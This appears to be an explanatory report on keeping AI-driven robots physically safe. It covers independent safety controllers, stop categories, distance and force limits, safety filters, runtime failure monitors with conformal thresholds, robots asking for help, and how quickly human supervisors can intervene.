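Nobody can record every combination of disturbances. LIBERO-MOR's 22 disturbances at three strengths make 2,079 possible pairs and 41,580 possible groups of three for a single task. Scale can therefore work only if large models learn to handle combinations missing from their data. People do this routinely, and larger models may well get better at it. LIBERO-MOR, RoboPRO and Sawada and Kasahara's study didn't include Xiaomi-Robotics-1. A fair test would expose it, or another model trained on a similar scale, to disturbances its developers hadn't seen.

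## How can a robot stay safe when its AI is wrong?

Engineers usually let the AI propose movements and have a separate, simpler system limit or stop them if necessary. This system checks a few things it can measure, such as whether something has entered the zone in front of the robot or whether an arm is moving too fast, so it doesn't have to work out whether the AI has interpreted the scene correctly.

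Cutting the power works well for a cart, which is normally safe once it stands still, but less well for a two-legged robot, which falls over. Some companies also want a learned model to handle some of the safety system's functions, and people in the industry disagree about whether it ever should.

### A second computer

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the American company developed this design in stages for Digit, its two-legged warehouse robot. The third version of Digit had only a remote emergency stop, so its safety depended on a person noticing trouble in time. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but this created a new hazard because the robot fell if it lost contact with the controller. The company later put the controller on board, using a dedicated industrial computer called a programmable logic controller (PLC). According to Agility,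 the PLC can step in if the main control system has a software bug or makes a bad decision.

The programmable logic controller (PLC) in Agility's Digit robot probably can't catch every bad decision the AI makes. A speed limit will catch an attempt to swing an arm too fast, but the robot could lower a heavy box onto someone's hand while keeping every speed and joint angle within limits. Agility doesn't list the decisions the PLC can catch. It also doesn't rely on the PLC alone, since every Digit it has deployed works behind physical barriers.

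The safety program also needs to keep running when the AI software crashes. The next Digit will use NVIDIA's IGX Thor computer, which has a section reserved for safety programs. This section has its own power, clock and connections, according to NVIDIA's launch post for its Halos safety system.

### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop, which differ in what happens to the motors' power.

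| Category | Power to the motors | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The controller cuts it immediately | An arm whose brakes lock when the power goes |
| 1 | It stays on while the robot slows down, then the controller cuts it | A fast or heavy arm, or a robot on legs |
| 2 | It stays on, even after the robot has stopped | A short pause while someone walks past |

A category 0 stop depends least on software, so it is the easiest to trust, but a heavy arm may travel some way before its brakes hold it. A category 1 stop uses the motors to brake, so they and their controller have to keep working a little longer. A category 2 stop lets the robot resume quickly but leaves the motors live, so a safety function has to check that the robot is standing still and cut the power if it moves. An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1.

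None of the categories determines when the robot may start again. In 2015, a driverless forklift in Washington State stopped as intended, then restarted by itself and killed a man.

### Redundancy and performance levels

Many safety systems have two channels. An emergency stop button, for example, opens two electrical contacts, and two processors compare the signals they receive. If the signals differ, the robot stops, so one broken part can't disable the button undetected.

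ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades safety functions from performance level a, the lowest, to e. At level d, a safety function should fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. Digit's safety PLC provides functions at this level, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. If 500 robots each worked 6,000 hours a year, a rate just under that limit would mean about three dangerous failures a year across the fleet. Such a failure could injure someone only if they needed the safety function before anyone found the fault.

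A performance level describes how reliably a safety function works, not whether the designer chose the right function. The forklift's obstacle sensor could have met the highest level without covering the space under the forks.

Redundancy also helps less when both channels have the same weakness. Suppose two detectors each miss one person in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same person about once in a million. But if a tenth of the misses have a shared cause, such as dust or darkness, both will fail about once in 10,000, a hundred times as often. Pairing a camera with a laser scanner therefore improves safety more than adding a second camera.

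### The distance formula

A robot that works near people without a fence can protect them by keeping far enough away to stop before anyone reaches it. Engineers call this speed and separation monitoring. ISO published a formula for the distance in a 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, and took the method into its main robot standard in 2025. For constant speeds, it comes to this:

*S = vₕ(Tᵣ + Tₛ) + vᵣTᵣ + B + M*

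*S* is the smallest safe distance, *vₕ* is the person's speed towards the robot and *vᵣ* is the robot's speed towards the person. *Tᵣ* is the time the system takes to react and *Tₛ* is the time the robot then takes to stop. *B* is how far the robot travels while braking. *M* combines several margins, including one for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot, and one for how far someone could reach into the zone before a sensor detects them.

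Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot moving at 1 metre per second. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, the robot takes another 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop, and the margins add up to 0.3 metres. The right-hand column shows what happens if an AI model needs an extra 0.3 seconds to process the camera image.

| Part of the distance | Basic system | With 0.3 s of AI processing |
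|---|---|---|
| The person walks towards the robot | 0.64 m | 1.12 m |
| The robot travels before it brakes | 0.10 m | 0.40 m |
| The robot brakes | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Margins | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| **Total** | **1.19 m** | **1.97 m** |

The extra processing adds 0.78 metres, which many warehouse aisles don't have room for. Relying on the policy itself to stop the robot could add another 1.3 metres if the policy commits to half a second of movement at a time, as some action-chunking policies do. A scanner wired directly to the safety controller avoids that delay.

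Slowing to 0.25 metres per second, with equally hard braking, cuts the basic distance to about 0.6 metres. But the formula is only useful once the system has detected the person. If somebody steps out from behind a pallet half a metre away, the robot is already too close, so it has to slow down before it reaches the corner.

### Force limits

Some robots are allowed to touch people, within limits that ISO/TS 15066 sets for different parts of the body. The limits are based mainly on when contact begins to hurt. If the robot presses someone against a surface, the limit is 140 newtons for the chest or the hand and 65 newtons for the face. For a brief knock, the limit doubles for most parts of the body, but not for the face or skull.

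An engineer can convert a force limit into a speed limit by treating the body as a spring:

*v = F / √(μk)*, where *1/μ = 1/mₕ + 1/mᵣ*

*F* is the force limit, *k* is the stiffness of that part of the body, and *mₕ* and *mᵣ* are the masses of the body part and of the robot's moving parts. For the chest, the specification gives a force limit of 280 newtons for a brief knock, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a mass of 40 kilograms. A robot with 10 kilograms of moving parts may therefore move at up to 0.63 metres per second, while one with 40 kilograms has to stay below 0.40 metres per second.

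These calculations assume that the engineer knows what will touch the person. A conventional arm may handle the same plastic part all day, so the engineer can measure that contact once. An AI-driven arm that picks objects from a pile might hold a cushion and then a screwdriver, and the same force does much more damage through a sharp point. Limits on the arm also do little to protect someone if a humanoid falls on them. Even a small one like Unitree's G1, at just over 30 kilograms, would press on a person's chest with about 300 newtons, more than twice the limit for sustained force.

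### Safety filters

Instead of stopping the robot, a safety filter can change the AI's command. It looks for the command closest to the one the AI proposed that still obeys a safety rule. One common method, the control barrier function, uses this rule:

*dh/dt ≥ −αh*

Here *h* measures how far the robot is from danger, and *α* sets how quickly it may use up that margin. Suppose *h* is *d* − 0.5, where *d* is the distance to a person in metres, and *α* is 1 per second. If the person is standing still, the robot may approach at no more than *d* − 0.5 metres per second. If the AI commands 1 metre per second, the filter leaves the command unchanged at 2 metres, cuts it to 0.5 metres per second at 1 metre, and cuts it to zero at half a metre.

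If the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the limit at 2 metres becomes −0.1, so the robot has to back away. If there were a wall behind the robot, no command would satisfy the rule, and another safeguard would have to take over, most likely a protective stop.

The filter can fail because it relies on a distance measurement. If the perception software classifies a kneeling worker as part of a pallet, and the rule allows the robot to come closer to pallets than to people, the filter will let a dangerous command through. If the software misses the worker, the filter may use the distance to the wall behind them. So a filter protects well against bad planning but poorly against bad perception, unless its measurements come from a source other than the perception software. A filter that runs on the robot's ordinary computer also has no performance level, so an engineer would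 normally still want an independent stop.

### Should a learned model be the safety function?

In the cases so far, other systems guard against the AI's errors. Safety is harder to ensure when a learned model detects people and so determines whether the robot has to stop. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026), by Michael Bearman, accepts that AI can make warehouses more productive but rejects giving it this role.

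A safety laser scanner reacts to anything large enough in its zone, so it stops for a worker or a pallet without having to tell them apart. Engineers can also list most of the ways it fails, such as a dirty window or a broken motor, and have the scanner test itself for them. When a learned model misses a person, there may be no broken part for a self-test to find.

Scanners miss people too, because many scan at one height and they can't see round a rack. NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* proposes mounting cameras around the building to cover blind corners and high racks, and using learned models to find people in the images. NVIDIA claims that traditional safety can't work any more now that robots are leaving their cages. It sells the computers and software for the alternative, and it gives no figures for how many people its cameras detect that scanners miss. Still, cameras around a building can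 see places that scanners can't, and one on the wall might have seen the man under the forks in 2015.

Learned models probably don't need to be kept out of safety systems entirely. If a model can only add stops to those the scanner already triggers, people are no less protected when it misses someone than they were without it, and the main drawback is unnecessary stops. However, a manager who trusts the model too much might take down a fence. The objection to using a learned model is much stronger when it can switch off another safeguard because it detects nobody.

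In NVIDIA's main example, an autonomous forklift is loading a trailer. Its onboard sensors may mistake the walls and cargo for obstacles, which makes it crawl or stop. NVIDIA therefore uses cameras outside the forklift. While the forklift is inside the trailer and the cameras show nobody in the loading area, the system mutes the forklift's own safety functions. When a worker enters the loading area, the system turns them back on.

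NVIDIA's system has a separate monitor that looks for blocked cameras, lost connections and images unlike the training data. If it finds any, the forklift's own safety functions resume. The final decision runs as a simple program on the isolated safety processor, but that processor will carry out a mistaken "nobody here" just as reliably as a correct one. The system also ignores reports that arrive too late. NVIDIA doesn't explain what happens if a late report is about a worker walking in, though the monitor for lost connections is presumably meant to deal with that. The testing and certification company TÜV Rheinland has inspected the safety concept, which is a weaker check than certifying a working installation.

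### Proving a low enough miss rate

Suppose a robot meets people ten times an hour, and its maker wants fewer than one dangerous miss in a million hours. That is the limit for performance level d, used here only as a benchmark because the standard wasn't written for perception errors. The robot could then miss fewer than one person in 10 million encounters.

If a test of *n* independent encounters produces no misses, the true miss rate is below about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. The maker would therefore need about 30 million encounters without a miss, or 3 million hours of operation. Running day and night, one robot would take more than 340 years, and a fleet of 500 would take about 250 days. A single miss would raise the requirement to about 47 million encounters, and the maker might have to start again after a software update.

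Testing on pictures doesn't solve this problem. A perfect score on 10,000 pictures shows only that the miss rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, and that limit is 3,000 times too high. A thousand frames of one worker in one coat also don't count as a thousand separate encounters. NVIDIA's system lets developers generate artificial camera images, which makes it easier to get enough test pictures. But someone then has to show that the artificial workers are as hard to recognise as real ones, including those kneeling beside black-wrapped pallets.

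A second safeguard makes the task much easier. If an independent scanner catches 99 of every 100 people the model misses, the model can miss up to one in 100,000, and 300,000 encounters would be enough to show that it meets that limit. The forklift in the trailer loses most of that benefit because it mutes its own sensors just when it relies on the cameras.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report on AI in functional safety, and a more detailed specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. Agility, which is contributing to the specification, wants makers to measure how well their models perform, identify why they fail and keep checking them after deployment. These steps seem sensible, but they don't establish how low the miss rate must be.

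NVIDIA also has a leading role in the specification and runs a laboratory that inspects how customers have built its safety products into their robots. Agility is using this laboratory for Digit. An outside body such as TÜV Rheinland must issue the final certificate, but NVIDIA says that customers don't need to have its platform reassessed from scratch. That saves a lot of work, but a mistake in the original assessment could carry over into many different robots.

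### When stopping is dangerous

Agility's robots balance all the time, so they could fall, co-founder Jonathan Hurst says in an article on Stacker. The company's robot Digit therefore has a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot can stop without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. The stop depends on the motors, battery and balancing software still working. If one of them caused the emergency, the robot may fall anyway, which is a good reason to keep people out of its reach. Sárosi lists control methods that cope with broken parts and falls among the recent trends in humanoid research.

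A surgical robot, by contrast, has no single state that is safe throughout an operation. If its instrument is holding a bleeding artery closed, letting go could be worse than staying still, but if the patient moves, staying rigid could tear tissue. The automatic stop in the live-rabbit experiment was safe largely because a surgeon was there to take over.

An arm with locking brakes will hold its position after a power cut, but a vacuum gripper may drop its load. ISO's robot standard therefore requires grippers to keep hold of a load when the power fails if dropping it would be dangerous. If somebody is under a forklift's raised forks, keeping the forks still is safer than lowering them.

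Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends that automation teams define approved exit states in advance, so that a robot responds correctly when its permission to act is withdrawn. A humanoid carrying a box, for example, might put the box down, step back and kneel. Each extra step takes time and requires more of the robot to be working, so the plan still needs a cruder stop as a backup.

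Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* takes a similar idea further. It presents the view of FORT Robotics, which makes robot safety systems, that today's safety layers have too little information about the situation and so default to the worst case. It argues for several levels of response and a middle layer that understands "environmental intent". Several levels of response are a good idea, but the middle layer sounds a lot like another learned model, and someone would have to prove that it was reliable enough too.

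### A robot that kneels

Agility announced its next robot, Digit 5, in September 2026 (*Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work*, 2026). The company says the robot continuously monitors for people and responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position" (quoted in Tangermann, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, 2026). In a promotional video, it drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, says the response depends on "exactly what sort of human presence is detected" (quoted in Pearl, *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans*, 2026).

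Kneeling makes it safer for the robot to simply switch off, as a cart can, because the robot has less far to fall. Agility calls the aim "cooperative safety", meaning that the robot works in the same space as people, at a safe distance and without barriers.

That distance has to allow for the time the robot takes to kneel. Agility's account doesn't give a time, but suppose the robot in the earlier calculation needs 1.5 seconds, instead of 0.3, to stop and get down. The safe distance rises from 1.19 metres to 3.11, because the person keeps walking in the meantime. Somebody who comes round a blind corner may well be closer than that. Stopping first and kneeling afterwards would help, provided the robot doesn't fall in between.

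Sensors outside the robot could give it more warning. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that FORT Robotics is supplying systems that let the robot detect more than its own sensors can, along with a hand-held device that lets a manager stop it immediately.

Digit 5 will run its human detection on NVIDIA's IGX Thor, so AI will perform part of a safety function and eventually help replace a fence. Agility's account includes no miss rate and no results from trials with people. The video shows the intended behaviour when one person comes round one corner, which can't replace evidence from 30 million encounters. Customers may have better evidence by 2027, when the robot is due to ship.

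### What the technical standards cover

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. IBF Solutions' *New edition of standards for robot safety and collaborative robots* describes the February 2025 edition as a thorough revision of the 2011 version. Part 1 covers the robot itself, which it treats as an incomplete machine, and Part 2 covers the finished application, including the gripper, workpieces and surroundings. This division makes sense because an arm that is harmless with a soft gripper may be dangerous with a blade. The new edition also absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066, including the rules on distance and contact. Carole Franklin, who directs standards at the American automation industry association A3, told The Robot Report that the revisions bring clearer guidelines and new classifications.

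Part 1 of ISO's *Robotics* (2025) doesn't apply to medical or healthcare robots, consumer products or service robots that the public can reach. It therefore covers a robot arm in a factory, but probably not the same arm serving coffee in a hospital lobby.

ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless trucks, covers most automated guided vehicles and many autonomous mobile robots. It requires them to detect people in their path, which testers check with two cylinders. One is 20 centimetres thick and 60 long and lies on the floor. The other is 7 centimetres thick and 40 high and stands upright, roughly like a leg. The cylinders are good tests of a scanner because it reacts to any solid object. They are much weaker tests of a learned model, which might recognise a cylinder but miss a kneeling worker, or the reverse.

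ISO is also drafting ISO 26058-1, a standard for other industrial mobile robots. According to ISO's summary, it leaves trucks to ISO 3691-4 and balancing robots to another standard.

Existing safety standards don't fully cover balancing robots at industrial sites. The British standards body BSI explains that ISO 3691-4 excludes them, that ISO 10218 doesn't deal with the risks of moving around, and that ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, doesn't cover industrial sites. ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant to fill this gap. It applies to robots, legged or wheeled, that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power.

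In June 2026 this standard was a committee draft, open for consultation. Novanta is taking part in the work, and its *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* says that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. That suggests publication around mid-2028, after a wider round of comments and voting and then final approval. If both schedules hold, Digit 5 will go on sale before the standard is published.

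According to Sethi in *Safety in Motion*, Agility employee Kevin Reese is the project leader in the US delegation, alongside representatives of Boston Dynamics and A3. Few people outside these companies have much experience of making humanoids safe, so the companies' involvement in the draft is hard to avoid, but they also have an interest in rules that their own robots can meet. Novanta says the group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. This leaves room for better methods, but it also makes the quality of each manufacturer's evidence more important.

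Even when it is finished, ISO 25785-1 won't cover every humanoid. It applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it wouldn't have covered the kung fu show in Urumqi. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls, and many of today's humanoids still depend on remote control. Part 2 will deal with how to fit the robots into a particular site. ISO standards are voluntary in themselves, and their legal weight varies by country.

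## Can a robot tell that it is about to fail?

A robot can often tell that it is about to fail, but it does so least reliably in unfamiliar situations, where it most needs the warning. The warning comes from a runtime monitor, software that watches the robot during operation and raises an alarm or intervenes when failure looks likely. In 2026 tests on real robot arms, monitors could work fairly well on tasks they had data for but did much worse on new ones. Because a working robot seldom fails, even a good monitor usually raises more false alarms than true ones.

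### What monitors look for

Suppose an arm controlled by a vision-language-action model (VLA) is putting a cup on a shelf, and the cup starts to slip.

Developers can train a detector of unfamiliar input on successful runs alone, without collecting any failures. Its score rises when the current scene differs from those runs. But a harmless change, such as a new tablecloth, can also raise the score, and *SAFE* (2025) argues that general-purpose robots often take on new tasks without failing.

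Other monitors have the policy produce several movements from the same image and check how much they differ, which works because many policies choose movements partly at random. If the movements differ widely, the policy may have no good answer, or it may have several that would work equally well, such as passing left or right of a bottle. The repeated sampling takes time. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) timed one such monitor, STAC, at 224 milliseconds per check, compared with 67 for the policy alone.

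A probe reads the policy's internal state, which is the list of numbers the policy computes while turning an image into movement. The SAFE monitor works this way and adds less than a millisecond of delay. It must be trained on recorded failures as well as successes, and it needs access to the policy's internals, which a robot's buyer may not have.

A second model can also estimate from the camera images how much of the task the robot has completed, which helps detect a stalled arm. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, uses both stalled progress and inconsistent behaviour as warning signs, and needs no failure data for either. A slipping cup may be harder to detect because it looks so much like one that isn't slipping. Liu and colleagues found that one progress model, RoboMeter, gave fairly high scores to some failed runs.

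Some newer monitors also predict future states. One part of ReAP evaluates the current image, while another predicts the state the robot will reach if it carries out the movements the policy has just proposed. ReAP can therefore raise an alarm before the arm moves.

### From recorded runs to a risk score

To build a SAFE monitor for a real robot arm, the researchers had the arm attempt 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or putting a lid on a pot. They kept 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each task. A person labelled each run as a success or a failure but did not mark when the failed runs went wrong.

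For every step of every run, the researchers saved the policy's internal state, *e*. They then trained a small network, *g*, to turn each state into a number, and added the numbers up as the run went on:

*sₜ = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(eₜ))*

The function *σ* maps each number to a value between 0 and 1. Training raises the total, *sₜ*, in failed runs and lowers it in successful ones. When the arm later attempts a task, the total should rise slowly while the attempt goes well and faster once something goes wrong, such as an object slipping out of the gripper.

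The labels are crude because the first seconds of a failed run often look normal. Liu and colleagues therefore used a target that rises gradually from 0 to 1 over each failed run. In simulation, this moved their detector's average first alarm from 95% of the way through a failed run to 45%, counting a missed failure as 100%.

A more serious weakness for safety is that the labels, like ordinary benchmark scores, count a run as a success if it completes the task, even if it was dangerous. The monitor therefore learns to treat the danger as normal. Detecting danger would require labels for dangerous events, which these studies didn't use.

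### Setting the threshold

A score of 12 is meaningful only when compared with a threshold for what counts as too high. Conformal calibration sets this threshold from past runs so that errors stay below a chosen rate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the general method.

In its simplest form for a robot, an engineer takes *n* successful runs that played no part in training, notes the highest score in each, and sorts these scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position *k*:

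*k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉*

Here *α* is the acceptable rate of false alarms, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 50 runs and a rate of 5%, *k* is 49, so the threshold is the second-highest score. If a new successful run resembles the other 50, its score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the ranking. It triggers an alarm only if it takes one of the top two places, which has a chance of 2 in 51, or 3.9%.

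Low rates need a lot of runs. To promise a false-alarm rate of 1%, the engineer needs at least 99 successful ones.

A single threshold suits SAFE badly, because its score grows with time even when nothing is wrong. SAFE and ReAP therefore use thresholds that change during the run. In ReAP the threshold is:

*δₜ = μₜ + q · mₜ*

At moment *t*, successful runs have an average score of *μₜ*, and *mₜ* reflects how much their scores normally vary. To find *q*, the engineer ranks whole runs by how far each one's score rises above the average at its worst moment. Calibrating each moment separately would give a successful run another chance of a false alarm at every step.

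*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) also sets its threshold from successful runs.

The guarantee limits false alarms on good runs, but it doesn't limit missed failures. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that the guarantee holds even when the score is random noise. A random score calibrated to 5% would flag about 5% of good runs, but it would also catch only about 5% of failures. Combining monitors can also raise the false-alarm rate. If either of two monitors can raise the alarm and each has a limit of 5%, the combined false-alarm rate can reach 10%.

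### When new runs don't resemble the old ones

The new run is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the ranking only if it comes from the same conditions as the old runs. This assumption is a problem for a safeguard meant to catch unfamiliar situations. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists changed surroundings, different operator behaviour, worn hardware and drifting sensors as ordinary things that break it.

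In SAFE's own tests, the researchers calibrated the monitor's threshold on familiar tasks and then tried it on unfamiliar ones. False alarms exceeded the chosen rate on three of five benchmarks.

Those tests also measured how well the scores separated failed runs from successful ones across all thresholds. The measure, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 50%. On unseen tasks in simulation, SAFE averaged 78%, against 74% for the best alternative. On the real arm, no method scored above 64%. *SAFE* suggests that the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common inside the policy.

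Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tried to fix this by adding more varied runs to train SAFE's probe and set its threshold. To produce these runs, they put distracting objects such as a soft toy in the scene, changed the background and reworded the instructions, then ran the policy again. The tests on a real arm used pick-and-place tasks with larger changes, including new objects, new tasks, clutter, different lighting and different starting positions.

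The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct. A perfect monitor scores 1.

| Policy and setting | Flag every run | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST had higher F1 scores than SAFE in every test, but with π0 on the real arm both scored lower than a rule that flags every run. That comparison is a little unfair, because more than half of those runs failed and F1 doesn't count good runs that are correctly left unflagged. Flagging every run therefore scores well, though it would be useless in a warehouse. The SAFECAST and SAFE scores are also averages over a wide range of alarm settings, including some that nobody would choose. But scores were lower at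 the stricter settings. At the setting meant to flag 10% of good runs, SAFECAST scored 0.30 with π0, which probably means it caught only about a fifth of the failures.

More variety didn't always help either. In simulation, detection was generally worse with lighting, texture and other changes added than with only distracting objects and reworded instructions. Rajaprakash and colleagues say their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee when conditions change.

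### Newer tests on real arms

Liu and colleagues tested ReAP on a two-armed robot, with 40 test runs for each of three tasks. They trained a separate monitor for each task, so these results show performance only on tasks the monitors were trained on. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged, and guessing gives 50%.

| Task | Robot's success rate | SAFE probe | ReAP |
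|---|---|---|---|
| Folding cloth | 60% | 69% | 71% |
| Stacking plates | 75% | 89% | 90% |
| Picking up cubes | 50% | 68% | 80% |

ReAP's lead is convincing only for the cubes, and even there another monitor, FIPER, tied with it. At a 75% success rate, about 10 of 40 runs would be failures, so one more missed failure would lower the balanced accuracy by about 5 points. The monitor only recorded its alarms, so the experiment does not show that acting on them would have saved a run.

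Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight*, tested another monitor that looks ahead, using four policies on two types of real robot arm. Its ROC-AUC ranged from 79% to 93%. It was the best for three of the policies, while a simpler detector of unfamiliar input was best for the fourth.

### Counting the alarms

Suppose a robot attempts 1,000 tasks and fails at 20. A monitor that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of successful runs would miss 2 failures and raise 18 true alarms and 49 false ones, so only 27% of its alarms would be true.

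The first three rows of the table use this monitor with different numbers of failures. The last two rows have 20 failures each and use the rates that ReAP achieved in one simulated test with each policy.

| Case (1,000 tasks) | True alarms | False alarms | Misses | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 failures | 18 | 49 | 2 | 27% |
| 500 failures | 450 | 25 | 50 | 95% |
| 2 failures | about 2 | 50 | about 0 | 3% |
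| ReAP with π0 | 17 | 33 | 3 | 34% |
| ReAP with OpenVLA | 17 | 274 | 3 | 6% |

Laboratory tests tend to resemble the second row, because researchers need many failures to measure how well a monitor works. The same monitor performs far worse in a workplace, where failures are rarer and a larger share of its alarms are false. Improving the robot increases that share further, because there are fewer real failures but the same number of false alarms.

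How much the false alarms matter depends on what happens after an alarm. If the robot pauses for ten seconds, 49 false alarms add about eight minutes of delay. If a person has to spend two minutes on each of the 67 alarms, that takes over two hours, and the person may stop taking them seriously. One sensible arrangement is to set a low threshold for slowing down and a higher one for calling somebody.

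The two misses are a reason to keep the scanner and the protective stop. A monitor that misses a tenth of failures is far less reliable than engineers expect a safety function to be.

### How early is early enough?

An alarm has to come early enough to leave time for the monitor's check and for the response. If a robot arm needs 0.3 seconds to stop and the monitor takes 0.1 seconds, a warning half a second before the failure is just enough for an automatic stop. It would be of little use to someone who has to look up, understand the problem and reach for a button.

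Liu and colleagues used a separate AI model to estimate from images when each simulated failure began, then compared that moment with the time of the monitor's alarm. Among the failures that the monitor ReAP caught, its alarm came before the failure began by an average of 8% of the run's length with OpenVLA and 4.5% with π0. In a failed run of 535 steps at 20 steps a second, those leads are about two seconds and one second. FIPER had the best balanced accuracy of the monitors with OpenVLA, but its alarm came an average of almost half a run after the failure began.

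The deadline also depends on whether the robot can undo the mistake. A late alarm is still useful after a missed grasp, but an alarm about a wrong cut has to come before the movement starts. ReAP forecast ten steps ahead for most policies, or half a second at that speed. Forecasting 20 or 30 steps ahead made detection slightly worse.

### Robots that ask for help

A robot can also ask a person before it acts, which removes most of the time pressure. KnowNo, the method in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), uses conformal prediction to decide when to ask. The robot lists possible next actions, gives each a confidence score, and removes those below a calibrated threshold. If someone says "bring me the cup" and only one cup remains on the list, the robot fetches it. If two remain, it asks which one.

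*Introspective Planning* (2024) compared KnowNo with its own version, in which the robot explains its reasoning before choosing. Both aimed for 85% success. The explanation step produced more precise lists of possible actions. The paper also gives examples of KnowNo asking for help unnecessarily and of it going ahead when it shouldn't have.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) separates an unclear request, where the robot should ask the user, from a missing skill, where it should request more training. Asking "which cup?" doesn't help if the robot can't pick up either one. *Assistron* (2026) instead hands control to a person at a fixed stage. The robot reaches towards the object by itself, and the person uses a joystick for the delicate contact.

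Asking for help takes up people's time, and the help isn't always useful. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a robot on records of when past interventions had been useful and how well the robot had managed alone. In simulation and a study with a physical robot, the resulting policy made fewer unnecessary requests and supported novices better without making experts perform worse.

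The wording of a request also matters, because "Please move the box" is unclear in a room with six boxes. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) describes an earlier method that chooses a more specific phrase when a listener could misunderstand a short one. The paper argues that such research has paid too little attention to how much the listener knows about the scene or the robot.

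All these methods rely on some sign of uncertainty or difficulty, so they would not prompt a robot to ask for help if it mistook a kneeling worker for part of a pallet and its confidence in that classification was high.

### Watching a whole fleet

If each robot has one close call a month, a fleet of 500 will have more than a dozen a day. With a shared near-miss log, an engineer can see whether most of these close calls happen at the same corner or began with the same software version. The log should include protective stops, human takeovers and unexpected contacts as well as the monitor's alarms, because the monitor raises no alarm for a failure it misses. Each entry, like an injury report, needs the software version and sensor data. Liu and colleagues mention a research system, Sirius-Fleet, that uses a visual model's predictions to direct human help across a fleet of robots.

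Fleet data can also reveal drift. Suppose the monitors flagged 50 of 1,000 good runs before an update and 80 of 1,000 afterwards. Chance alone would rarely produce such a jump. One robot doing 200 tasks a day needs five days to collect 1,000 runs, while 50 robots working round the clock need about two and a half hours. The jump could mean that the robots got worse, the monitors lost their calibration or someone changed the lighting, so a person still has to review some of the runs, including ones without an alarm.

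An update that improves a robot can make its monitor less accurate. Zhang and colleagues trained a monitor on runs by one policy, ACT, and tested it on another, π0.5. Its ROC-AUC was 56%, barely better than guessing, compared with 87% for a monitor trained on π0.5's own runs. They suggest that π0.5 often recovers from mistakes, for instance by picking up the next toy and coming back for the one it missed. A monitor trained without examples of recovery could misclassify one as a failure.

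A probe like SAFE is especially vulnerable to policy updates, because retraining can change what the policy's internal numbers mean. The cautious approach is to install the new version on a few robots first, record new runs, and use them to retrain or recalibrate the monitor before the rest of the fleet relies on it.

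## Can a human supervisor step in in time?

A supervisor can usually help a robot that has stopped and is waiting for an answer, but can rarely protect someone a moving robot is about to hit. Even an attentive person takes a second or two to react, and few people stay attentive to a machine that hardly ever goes wrong. One person may manage ten robots as long as they don't all need help at once, but a power cut or a bad software update can easily leave all ten needing it.

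### From noticing the danger to stopping the robot

Suppose a transport robot is heading for a kneeling worker at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, and a supervisor nearby has an emergency stop within reach. In the table, the supervisor takes two seconds to respond and the robot then brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared. The split of those two seconds between the steps is invented.

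| Step | Time | Distance the robot travels |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that something is wrong | 0.6 s | 0.90 m |
| Understand what is happening | 0.6 s | 0.90 m |
| Decide to stop the robot | 0.4 s | 0.60 m |
| Press the button | 0.4 s | 0.60 m |
| Wait for the robot to stop | 1.0 s | 0.75 m |
| **Total** | **3.0 s** | **3.75 m** |

If a supervisor has to stop the robot, it travels 3 metres before it starts to brake. A safety scanner that reacts in 0.1 seconds would stop it within 0.9 metres. If the worker is 2 metres away when the danger becomes visible, the scanner would prevent the collision, but the supervisor would react too late.

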